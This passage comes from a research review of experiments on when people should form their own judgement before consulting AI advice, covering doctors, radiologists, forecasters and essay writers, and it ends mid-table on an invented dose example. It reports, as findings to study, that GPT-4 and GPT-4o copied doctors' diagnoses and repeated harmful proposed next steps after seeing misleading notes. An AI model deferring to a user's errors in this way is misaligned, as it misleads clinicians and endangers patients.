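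Participants also had to resolve the disagreements without new evidence. The program was right in 64% of them. After looking at the photographs again, participants were right in 68%, only slightly better than if they had always accepted the program's answer. Their overall accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.5% for the program alone. If a reliable outside check had settled every disagreement, accuracy would have been about 98%.

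Kokje and colleagues also let people decide whether to see the advice. The 80 people in that experiment asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs. When they asked, they tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, and overall they did no better than when the advice appeared automatically. In another experiment, 77 people always saw the program's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. They asked for the score on 13% of the pairs, apparently when they doubted the program, and then became less likely to follow correct advice.

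### Rejected advice and lost time

People can be reluctant to give up an answer once they have committed to it. When the face-recognition program correctly contradicted participants, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. They were also less confident when they accepted a correction than when they rejected a wrong one. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increases underreliance.

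The table above supports only part of that conclusion. People who decided first rejected right answers on 40 pairs in 1,000, fewer than the 56 when the answer appeared at once. The 41% is high partly because it covers only pairs the person had already got wrong, which were probably the harder ones. The experiment with advice on request fits the conclusion better. People in that experiment did worse on pairs the program got right, often because they never looked at its answer.

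The first courtroom experiment shows how much accuracy someone loses by ignoring good advice. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who had seen its verdict judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it. The larger second experiment found no significant difference of this kind. These figures compare judgements made with and without the AI's verdict, so they don't show whether people who had judged first would then reject a correct one.

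Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured how much time a first answer takes. Participants chose a medicine for an imaginary alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

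In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with countdown timers on the screen. With the timers, people who answered before seeing the recommendation took 55 seconds per puzzle, and people who saw it immediately took 41. Answering first reduced overreliance, measured as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted, from 59% to 44%. But average scores per puzzle were similar, at 0.76 and 0.74.

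At those speeds, people can finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes when they answer first and 29 when they see the advice first. Multiplying by the average scores gives roughly 17 and 22 points. Seeing the advice first was therefore better for someone who needed to get through many small tasks and could tolerate some errors. It would be worse if one accepted error did more harm than several unfinished puzzles.

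In the experiment without timers, the two orders took almost the same time, 79 and 76 seconds, and overreliance was 36% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first experiment, with 159 people, timers were on in alternate five-minute blocks. Answering first took 17 seconds longer than seeing the recommendation first, whether or not the timers were on. People who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was gone, which may explain why the two experiments differ.

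In both experiments, people who accepted more bad recommendations in the first half tended to accept more in the second half as well. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the procedure to the person, for example by requiring people who accept too many recommendations to give their own answer first. They base this suggestion on an exploratory analysis and did not test the adapted procedure.

### How much weight the first forecast keeps

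Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied numerical forecasts by 69 people who played city managers as part of a university course. In each of 32 rounds, players read background information and made a forecast, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They then saw advice and made a final forecast. The first forecast counted for a quarter of the score, so players had a reason to take it seriously.

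In some rounds, players saw two recommendations, one supposedly from the city's own AI system and the other from a personal AI assistant. The researchers had set both numbers beforehand. They calculated which weighted average of the player's first forecast and the two recommendations came closest to players' final forecasts. The first forecast had a weight of 0.35, the city's system 0.37 and the personal assistant 0.28.

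When the city's system was the only adviser, its weight was 0.65, which also left 0.35 for the player's first forecast. Adding the second AI therefore seems to have reduced the weight on the first AI and not on the player's forecast, although the rounds involved different tasks and the estimates are imprecise. Together the two AIs had nearly two thirds of the weight, so if both were 100 too high and the player's first forecast was exactly right, the final forecast would be 65 too high.

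A different calculation suggests that players relied much less on the advice. When the researchers calculated the weight of advice in each round and averaged it across players, they got 0.38 for the city's system alone, close to the usual figures in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues. The estimate of 0.65 counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast, so players may have moved proportionally further when the gap was large. That would be a bad habit when checking an AI answer, because a large gap is the main reason to look for a mistake before changing one's own answer.

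Final forecasts were more accurate than first ones in every part of the game. In the first part, the average error fell from 69 to 46. Everyone made a forecast before seeing advice, so the experiment can't show whether this order helped, but it does show that people can record a first answer and still benefit from advice that is better than that answer.

The game also gives some idea of how much effort people will make to get a second opinion. In ten rounds, players could see the personal assistant's advice only by typing a code within a few seconds. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Part of the drop came from failed attempts, and the longer codes always came later, when players may have been tired. Still, 20 of the 69 players didn't obtain the advice in any of these rounds.

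### What short tasks with planted errors can show

These experiments isolate the effect of order well because they assign people at random and use cases with known answers. If two groups see the same case and the same wrong verdict, a clear difference between their judgements is probably due to when they saw the verdict. Researchers can also plant enough errors to study how people respond to wrong advice. The face-recognition program made only three errors in every 40 pairs, so Kokje and colleagues had little data on this.

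But planting many errors makes scepticism more useful than it would be with a better AI. The simulated AI was wrong in a third of the courtroom cases, the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments in about half of the problems, and the AI in the film questions almost every time. The same scepticism would do harm if errors were rare. If a face-recognition program were right 99% of the time and people treated its answers as they did in Kokje's experiment, they would be wrong on nearly 5% of the pairs, compared with 1% for the program.

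When researchers plant errors in an AI's advice, they also decide how much those errors overlap with the ones people would make themselves. Agudo and colleagues made the AI contradict fairly clear evidence, so a first answer would usually expose the mistake. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot give the wrong answers that people find tempting, so a hurried first answer would often have matched them. Neither experiment can show how often a baseline would catch the errors an AI makes in ordinary use. The 74% coverage in the face-matching experiment does come from errors a program made without the researchers planting them, but it applies to only one program and one task.

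The tasks also leave out most of what makes a comparison useful. Participants saw a verdict, a number or a short reply, so they had little to compare part by part and no chance to notice, for example, an item missing from a budget. They had no price list or source document to consult when their answer and the AI's differed. The experiments therefore test how people choose between two answers, but provide little evidence of how well they would investigate the difference.

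Most participants were also new to the task and had little to lose. Officials in Catalonia who use a computer system to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending depart from its rating only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. In their first experiment, five out of six people refused to confirm the AI's wrong verdict. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since the officials' figure includes cases where the system's rating was right, but people may well be more critical in a few minutes of an experiment than after months of routine use. Trials with doctors come closer to working conditions, because the participants are trained in the task and know which kinds of mistakes to expect.

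## Studies of doctors who judge before or after the AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared judging before the AI with judging after it among 70 American doctors, nearly all of them in internal medicine. Between December 2024 and January 2025, each doctor worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The cases described real patients, including their history, examination and test results. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians marked the answers out of 19 without knowing which group they came from.

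The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4 with added instructions on how to work with a physician. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to consult it from the start of each case. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google, then consulted the AI and kept or revised their answers. In both groups the AI could produce a table comparing its assessment with the doctor's. The table listed each candidate diagnosis, showed whether it came from the doctor, the AI or both, and summarised the evidence. This resembles comparing two answers part by part, except that the AI made the comparison.

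Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI gave its answer first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% without AI. The 75% comes from the second group's answers before they consulted the AI, not from a separate group, so their rise to 82% includes any gain from looking at each case again. The 85% comes from different doctors, who may have been slightly better or worse to begin with. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who used an ordinary chatbot did not do significantly better than those without one. The table and the added instructions may explain the better results in the later trial, but its doctors also had more experience with AI.

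The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to nearly 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first, and the researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a 10-point difference. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient, with an interval from 1 to 16. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely.

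Everett and colleagues give the AI's score when working alone as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. They also mention a median of 89.5%, which may explain the 90%. By either figure, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, but its score comes from only 30 answers and the difference wasn't significant.

After consulting the AI, doctors who had answered first raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. They averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the doctors who were meant to answer first hadn't followed the instructions, for example by giving the AI the case without their own answers. Excluding these six raised the group's average to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than the other group's.

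The trial used written cases, in which somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which facts to include. Doctors in a clinic do this themselves and may notice things that never reach the AI, which could make their independent judgement more useful than it was in the trial. The AI may also do better on tidy written cases, which resemble text it learned from, than on real patients' records. The trial therefore can't show which order would be better for patients.

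### Keeping the doctor's answer from the AI

Doctors who answered first pasted the case and their own answers into the AI together. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the researchers noticed signs that it was not doing so. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 (48%). The researchers also compared doctors' lists with 29 answers that the AI had given on the same two patients before any doctor had answered. Only one of these answers (3%) contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases when the AI had seen the doctor's answers and 24% when it had not.

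An AI's agreement is weaker evidence when it has read the doctor's answer, just as a person's is after reading the AI's. When the table attributes a diagnosis to both, the AI may have copied it from the doctor. Copying also makes the two orders harder to compare, because doctors who answered first received a less independent second opinion, which might account for some of the 8.9-point difference. The trial had no group in which the doctor answered first and the AI saw only the case.

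The sample covered only two of the six cases, but a larger analysis found the same effect. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used data from the trial to test GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o's list of diagnoses included at least three of the doctor's in 8% of runs when it saw only the case, and in 79% when it also saw the doctor's answers.

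They then tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the doctor's list left out the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o included it about 30 percentage points less often than when it saw only the case. The average drop across all the configurations was 5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, a later model from Google, showed no measurable drop. Results from 2024 models therefore probably exaggerate how far a current model would follow a doctor's mistake, but 14 of the 21 configurations still did significantly worse after seeing a misleading list.

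The misleading notes also included harmful proposals for next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the most dangerous ones, those that could lead to a patient's death, at least once in 20 attempts.

In practice, the doctor and the AI should each assess the case without seeing the other's answer. The doctor writes down a baseline assessment outside the chat, sends the AI only the facts of the case, and then compares the AI's answer with the baseline. A question such as "could this be lupus?" reveals the baseline, and a summary that includes only the facts supporting one diagnosis may do the same. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that readily agree with their users.

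Withholding the doctor's list can make the AI less accurate when the list is right. Models included the correct diagnosis about 20 points more often when the doctor's list contained it than when they were given only the case. Some of that gain was probably copying, and the doctor can still share the list after making the comparison. If the AI has already been given the doctor's answer, admitting doubt may help. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the misleading notes, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash included the correct diagnosis about as often as they did without the notes, or slightly more often.

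### Radiologists who recorded their findings first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI was an image-recognition program that analysed only the X-rays, so it could not copy the radiologists. Eleven radiologists saw the program's judgements together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional findings, then saw the program's and could change their own.

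Radiologists' final findings matched the program's 91% of the time when they saw its findings immediately and 89% when they recorded their own first. The gap was wider when the program marked a finding as present, with radiologists also reporting it in 71% of cases if they saw the program's output immediately and 65% if they answered first. Most of this difference came from findings that didn't need urgent care. For critical findings the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists look for these carefully regardless of the program's output.

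Recording findings first reduced agreement with the program whether it was right or wrong. The clearest evidence comes from findings on which experts seldom disagree:

| | Program's judgement shown at once | Radiologist records findings first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right when the program was right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologist right when the program was wrong | 62% | 66% |

At face value, recording findings first lowers accuracy by 2 points when the program is right and raises it by 4 when the program is wrong. It would improve overall accuracy only if the program were wrong more than a third of the time, and this program was wrong on about 6% of all findings. These figures are only a rough guide because the groups were small, and an error count gives every mistake equal weight, however harmful.

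After seeing the program's findings, radiologists changed only 70 of their own 10,560 provisional findings, equivalent to about 5% of those that conflicted with the program's. When they reported something the program hadn't, they said they would ask a colleague about it 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who had seen the program's findings from the start. For critical findings, the rates were 9% and 22%. These rates are uncertain because some participants never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that people who form a baseline first check disagreements less, which would be a serious weakness of the method.

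Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, but radiologists who recorded their findings first rated the program lower for speed. They called it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a task they have just finished. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine, offers another explanation. When advice arrives after a judgement, people tend to compare the two directly, and senior experts may experience a contradiction as a threat to their authority.

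The better order may also depend on which kind of error does more harm. In *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, Dai and Singh (2024) use a mathematical model in which the first judgement anchors the next. Putting the specialist first leads to fewer missed diagnoses in their model, because the specialist is less likely to adopt a mistaken all-clear from the AI, and the AI may still catch something the specialist missed. But this order can also produce more false alarms, because a specialist who rightly found nothing may defer to the AI when it reports disease in a high-risk patient. Dai and Singh therefore favour putting the specialist first for high-risk patients and the AI first for low-risk ones.

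The veterinary experiment did not support this prediction. When radiologists recorded their own judgments before seeing the program's, they missed 17% of the findings that were present and wrongly reported 9% of those that were absent. When they saw the program's judgments from the start, the rates were 16% and 8%. With 19 participants, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

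### How strongly wrong advice affects doctors

Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts estimate tumour cells alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, so an AI figure 10 points higher went with a final estimate 4.4 points higher. When the experts had only ten seconds for each image, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

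Everyone worked alone first, so the experiment can't show whether working in that order protected them. They may also have forgotten their earlier figures after two weeks. The weight of 0.44 may overstate the AI's influence, because an expert who looked at an image again without help might also have moved closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI's figure when it was accurate.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the decision that follows often depends on a threshold, such as the minimum of 25% tumour cells that one method of DNA sequencing needs. In 560 assessments with the AI, experts moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side 38 times and from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times, so their decisions got slightly worse even though their average estimate improved.

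Researchers have found larger effects when they made some of the advice wrong on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

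Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

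Another trial tested a remedy that used other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. They saw all the cues together, so the gain may not have come from the other models. A rating also gives a doctor less to compare with the AI's answer than a separate diagnosis would. Neither of these trials required doctors to record an answer before consulting the AI.

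Doctors don't always trust AI more than they trust each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first readings of mammograms by either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

### When the AI cites sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), doctors answered first and then saw advice from an AI. The errors in that advice were the AI's own, not planted by the researchers. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's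 answer, then gave their final answer. Several doctors reviewed the same CORA answer to a question, so CORA can't have copied it from any one doctor's first answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published figures allow a fuller breakdown of their 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
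| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the doctors would have done better to accept all its answers. When only one of the two was right, it was CORA 78% of the time, but the doctors' final answers were right only 64% of the time. They rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, simply because good advice was much more common.

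The doctors' first answers were right on 48 of the 92 occasions (52%) when CORA was wrong. Comparing answers might also have exposed some of the other 44 errors, if the doctor and CORA had chosen different wrong options. The figures imply an error correlation of about 0.15, close to the 0.12 in the face-matching experiment. Since this correlation is low, the doctors were wrong on those 44 occasions mainly because they made many mistakes overall.

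These doctors were far more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. They corrected 51% of their initial mistakes, perhaps because an answer with sources gives a doctor more to consider than a mark on a screen. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists also made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and their correction rate ranged from 35% to 47%. But more explanation doesn't always help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases alone and then saw a model's answer. When that answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than their first, or even worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't solve the problem.

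Citations had a similar drawback in the dermatology experiment. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

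Writing down the right answer beforehand therefore gave little protection against a wrong one that seemed to have evidence behind it. Doctors had some reason to trust the citations. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors reviewing its answer thought the sources supported it, and on 66% of the rest. But CORA had chosen those sources itself, and a search can find a passage that appears to support a wrong answer. To settle a disagreement, a doctor would do better to look for evidence independently, for example by reading what the relevant guideline recommends for that patient.

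## Experiments on working through a long task before using AI

A doctor who has written down only a diagnosis can see that the AI's is different, but not necessarily why. Someone who has first worked through a whole line of reasoning, using their own concepts, sources and method, can follow both arguments and find where they diverge.

Suppose a company has polluted a city's water and offers to deal with it if the city drops its lawsuits. The city council must decide whether to accept. A council member who has only estimated the clean-up cost has one figure to compare with the AI's. Another member has read the documents, drafted an argument and noted that nobody knows how harmful the chemical is at low concentrations. If the AI recommends accepting because the company will take responsibility for pollution above 50 parts per billion, the second member can see that the AI has ignored pollution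 below that level.

A person who starts from the AI's answer is less likely to notice such gaps. MIDAS warns researchers that AI tends to reproduce the most common way of framing a subject. Someone editing an AI draft can correct every sentence without asking what the framing leaves out.

### A decision based on seven documents

The council's decision comes from an experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, in which Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people in the United States to write an essay explaining what the city should do. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a government brochure on the chemical, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

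Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, with all seven documents loaded, for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Each of the eight groups had 39 to 52 people.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument from a list fixed in advance, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's reliability. It lost a point for each invention, writing error or repeated argument. A language model marked the essays. One of the researchers also marked the work of 100 participants by hand, and these marks matched the model's about 95% of the time on whether a given argument was present.

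| | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Valid arguments, 30 minutes | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than the group that got it at the end, but neither scored significantly higher than the group that never had it. So early access clearly beats late access when time is short, but it is less clear that AI helps at all.

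With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The two groups that began alone scored about 5.8, and the two that began with the chatbot about 4.6. Zhi and colleagues call this a trend, because their follow-up tests compared the groups one at a time and found no significant differences. They did find a significant interaction, meaning the effect of timing depended on how long people had. If the groups are combined in pairs, the published standard errors suggest that chance would seldom produce a gap of 1.2 points.

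Extra time raised scores much more for people who began without AI. With 30 minutes instead of 10, scores were 3.9 points higher in the late-access group and 3.0 points higher in the group without AI. The gain was 1.2 points with constant access, which was still significant, and a non-significant 0.7 points with early access.

One reason, based on the researchers' logs, may be that even limited use of the chatbot at the start narrowed what people went on to consider. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who began alone wrote roughly two more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them. People who began with the chatbot wrote at most 0.3 more, although its replies had shown them more valid arguments than the other group saw. Most of them had used it to summarise or clarify the documents, not to do the whole task.

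With 30 minutes, people with constant access also recalled significantly fewer documents than people without AI. The shortfall in the early-access group was only marginally significant, and the late-access group fell in between. People with constant access were significantly worse at judging which sources were trustworthy, with 34% of their ratings correct compared with 44% without AI. Both results matter for checking an AI answer. For example, someone who has forgotten a document can't notice that the AI left it out. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking didn't differ significantly between the access groups, so they may have been unaware of any loss.

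For people who had worked alone first, 10 minutes with the chatbot at the end did not raise the average score. It did make their essays significantly less one-sided than those of people without AI, measured as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. Essays by people with constant access were also significantly less one-sided than those written without AI, but they contained fewer arguments, which leaves less room for a difference. If every argument counts for one side or the other, the averages imply that late-access essays contained an average of 0.9 arguments for the less favoured side, compared with 0.5 for constant access and 0.4 for each of the other two groups.

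Working alone before using AI takes time. People given the chatbot at the start of a 10-minute session scored 3.8, while those given it at the end of a 30-minute session scored 5.8, about 50% higher in three times the time. The extra time may be worthwhile for a decision about a city's water but not for a routine memo. People who have only 10 minutes would do better to use the chatbot immediately. Among those who had 10 minutes and got the chatbot late, 38% said they had hardly used it or had avoided it.

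### Trying first in mathematics and writing

Zhi and colleagues built on two earlier experiments. One, reported in *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), tested whether people learn more from an AI explanation if they attempt the problem first. About 1,200 people worked on two practice problems like those in the SAT, an American university entrance test. Some tried each problem before seeing the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. The answer came alone, with a standard GPT-4 explanation, or with an explanation from GPT-4 instructed to teach simple strategies. After a one-minute break, everyone attempted two new problems without help.

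EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup* reports that people who tried first did better on the new problems whether or not they received an explanation. Among those who received one, accuracy was more than 10% higher for people who had tried first. Explanations also helped people who read them before trying, but less. The test came only minutes after the practice and covered four types of multiple-choice question, so it shows little about lasting knowledge.

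The other experiment, in *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), was on writing. Sixty people listed arguments for a health claim, for example that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

Ideas from the group that began alone overlapped significantly less with GPT-4's (average similarity score of 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the other group). The group that began alone produced more ideas, 5.6 compared with 3.9, but the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.063). The variety of each person's ideas didn't differ significantly. People who began alone felt more strongly that the work was theirs and were more confident in their creativity. They took about 12 minutes on average, compared with under 10 for the other group.

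The design probably explains some of the difference in overlap. People in the second group couldn't have copied their first three ideas from GPT-4, because they hadn't seen its suggestions yet. The result therefore doesn't show that starting alone made people more original after they opened the AI. No one assessed whether the ideas were good.

### Later experiments with mixed results

Nobody seems to have repeated the council experiment, but an experiment from October 2026 found a different effect of timing. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 148 teams of three design a product. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best, and 10 minutes reviewing them. Some teams had a language model only while collecting ideas, and others only while choosing. Experts rated the early-access teams' proposals 0.62 standard deviations more creative,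 while late-access teams did no better than teams without AI.

Teams with early access had about 20 ideas to choose from and discarded most of them, while the others had about four. Teams with late access often went back to looking for ideas. They used 29% of their queries in the choosing stage to ask for new options, compared with 11% for teams that had the model throughout, and they tended to keep the model's suggestions without comparing them with their own ideas. Only 5% of the text they submitted had existed before they got the model, compared with 22% for teams that never had it.

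Huang and colleagues argue that their finding is compatible with Qin's. In Qin's experiment, both groups got GPT-4 before they had selected anything, so the order affected how much they copied but not how well they chose. On this account, the most important factor is whether AI suggestions arrive while people are still comparing options. The late-access teams had formed something like a baseline, but they abandoned it instead of using it to judge the AI's proposals. Their task also rewarded having many ideas to choose from, unlike the council task, which rewarded close reading of a fixed set of documents.

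People can also gradually lose their baseline as they revise it with AI. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote down an idea and then refined it with AI. The refined ideas were less diverse than the originals when the AI led the work or made suggestions, but not when it asked questions.

Experiments on learning have produced conflicting results about whether early access to AI does harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some of them with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning after 12 problems, the people who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone throughout. This resembles the council experiment, in which people who lost the chatbot after the first third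 of their time gained little from the rest.

*Coach not crutch* (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI improved more on a test the next day than people who practised without it, despite making less effort. Just seeing an AI-written cover letter helped as much as practising with the tool. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who could use AI while learning a new topic scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, and the gain was still there a week later. These three experiments compared people with and without AI and didn't vary whether they worked alone first. But they show that starting with AI needn't leave people knowing less, particularly if it provides good examples or frees time for reading.

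### When the person's own reasoning is wrong

Working through a problem alone can also make people more attached to their own mistakes. Vanderbilt University (2016) describes research on students who explained their own solutions as a way of learning. In some situations, explaining reinforced theories that were often wrong and may have drawn attention away from evidence against them.

The council experiment somewhat supports this worry. Among people without AI, those given 30 minutes wrote about two more arguments than those given 10, but nearly all the extra arguments were for the side they already favoured. On the same assumption as before, the average number of arguments for the other side rose only from about 0.3 to 0.4.

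Opening the chatbot at the end helped some people. Of the 48 who had late access and 30 minutes, 15 made their essays less one-sided during the last 10 minutes. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer added an average of about two arguments in its favour that the chatbot had also given. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the city should accept or reject the offer, without revealing a preference, and received points on both sides. But the most common use of the chatbot among the 48, reported by 31%, was to confirm what they already thought.

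Adding the other side's arguments is easier than discovering that one's own are mistaken. The council's decision has no agreed correct answer, and a balanced essay about it can still depend on a misread document. The mathematics experiment used problems with correct answers, but people who tried first then learned whether they had been right, which could correct a mistaken method before it became a habit. A person checking an AI answer has no answer key, and may conclude that the AI is wrong when its answer differs from their own. The dermatology doctors in the previous section were in that position, and they kept about half of their initial mistakes.

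These experiments measured the quality of the work, its originality or what people learned, but none directly measured how many AI errors people caught. In testing, Zhi and colleagues found no case where their chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants probably had few factual errors to find. Qin and colleagues told people not to worry about whether their ideas were factually correct. In a second mathematics experiment, Kumar and colleagues used explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from seeing only the right answer. This shows that a flawed explanation can still teach a useful method, but not whether anyone noticed the flaws.

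In a talk published with *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Jake Hofman, one of the researchers on the mathematics study, describes an experiment that came closer to measuring whether people notice AI errors. People chose between pairs of cars using either ordinary web search or answers from GPT-3.5, without first making their own choice. When GPT-3.5 gave a wrong figure, they mostly failed to notice and often chose the wrong car. Highlighting figures according to the model's confidence in them greatly reduced this overreliance.

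## Experiments on finding the parts most likely to be wrong

The highlighting in the car experiment showed people which figures to doubt. People can also list an answer's likely weak points before reading it, so they know where to look.

A reader can write the list by splitting the task into the parts that any answer has to get right, then asking how each part could go wrong, how much that would change the result, and how easy the mistake would be to notice. The reader can then check the parts, starting with those where a mistake would change the result most and be hardest to notice. Some large mistakes, such as the age of 114 on the rigged calculator, are easy to see and need less deliberate checking.

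Engineers use a more formal version called failure mode and effects analysis, which hospitals adopted in the 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that a team usually scores each possible failure out of 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. They consider the multiplication invalid because a severity of 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad.

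The ranking method can change which failure comes first. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) studied radiotherapy for lung cancer. The failure with the highest product, 400, was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which had a severity of 5. Accepting a patient who was unsuitable for radiotherapy had a product of only 90 but a severity of 10, and it came first when they ranked by severity first. For a short list, sorting by the size of the effect and then by how well the mistake would be hidden avoids placing a less severe failure above a more severe one.

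### A medicine dose

Suppose someone asks a model how much of a liquid medicine to give a child every 12 hours. The medicine and its numbers are invented. The daily amount is 0.8 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 30 mg, split into two equal doses. The liquid contains 20 mg per mL, and the child weighs 20 kg (44 lb). The child needs 0.8 × 20 = 16 mg a day, which is 8 mg per dose, or 8 / 20 = 0.4 mL.

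The person can list the weak points without doing this calculation, and a few trial figures show how much each slip would matter:

| Weak point | Possible slip | Volume per dose | Error | Does the daily maximum expose it? |
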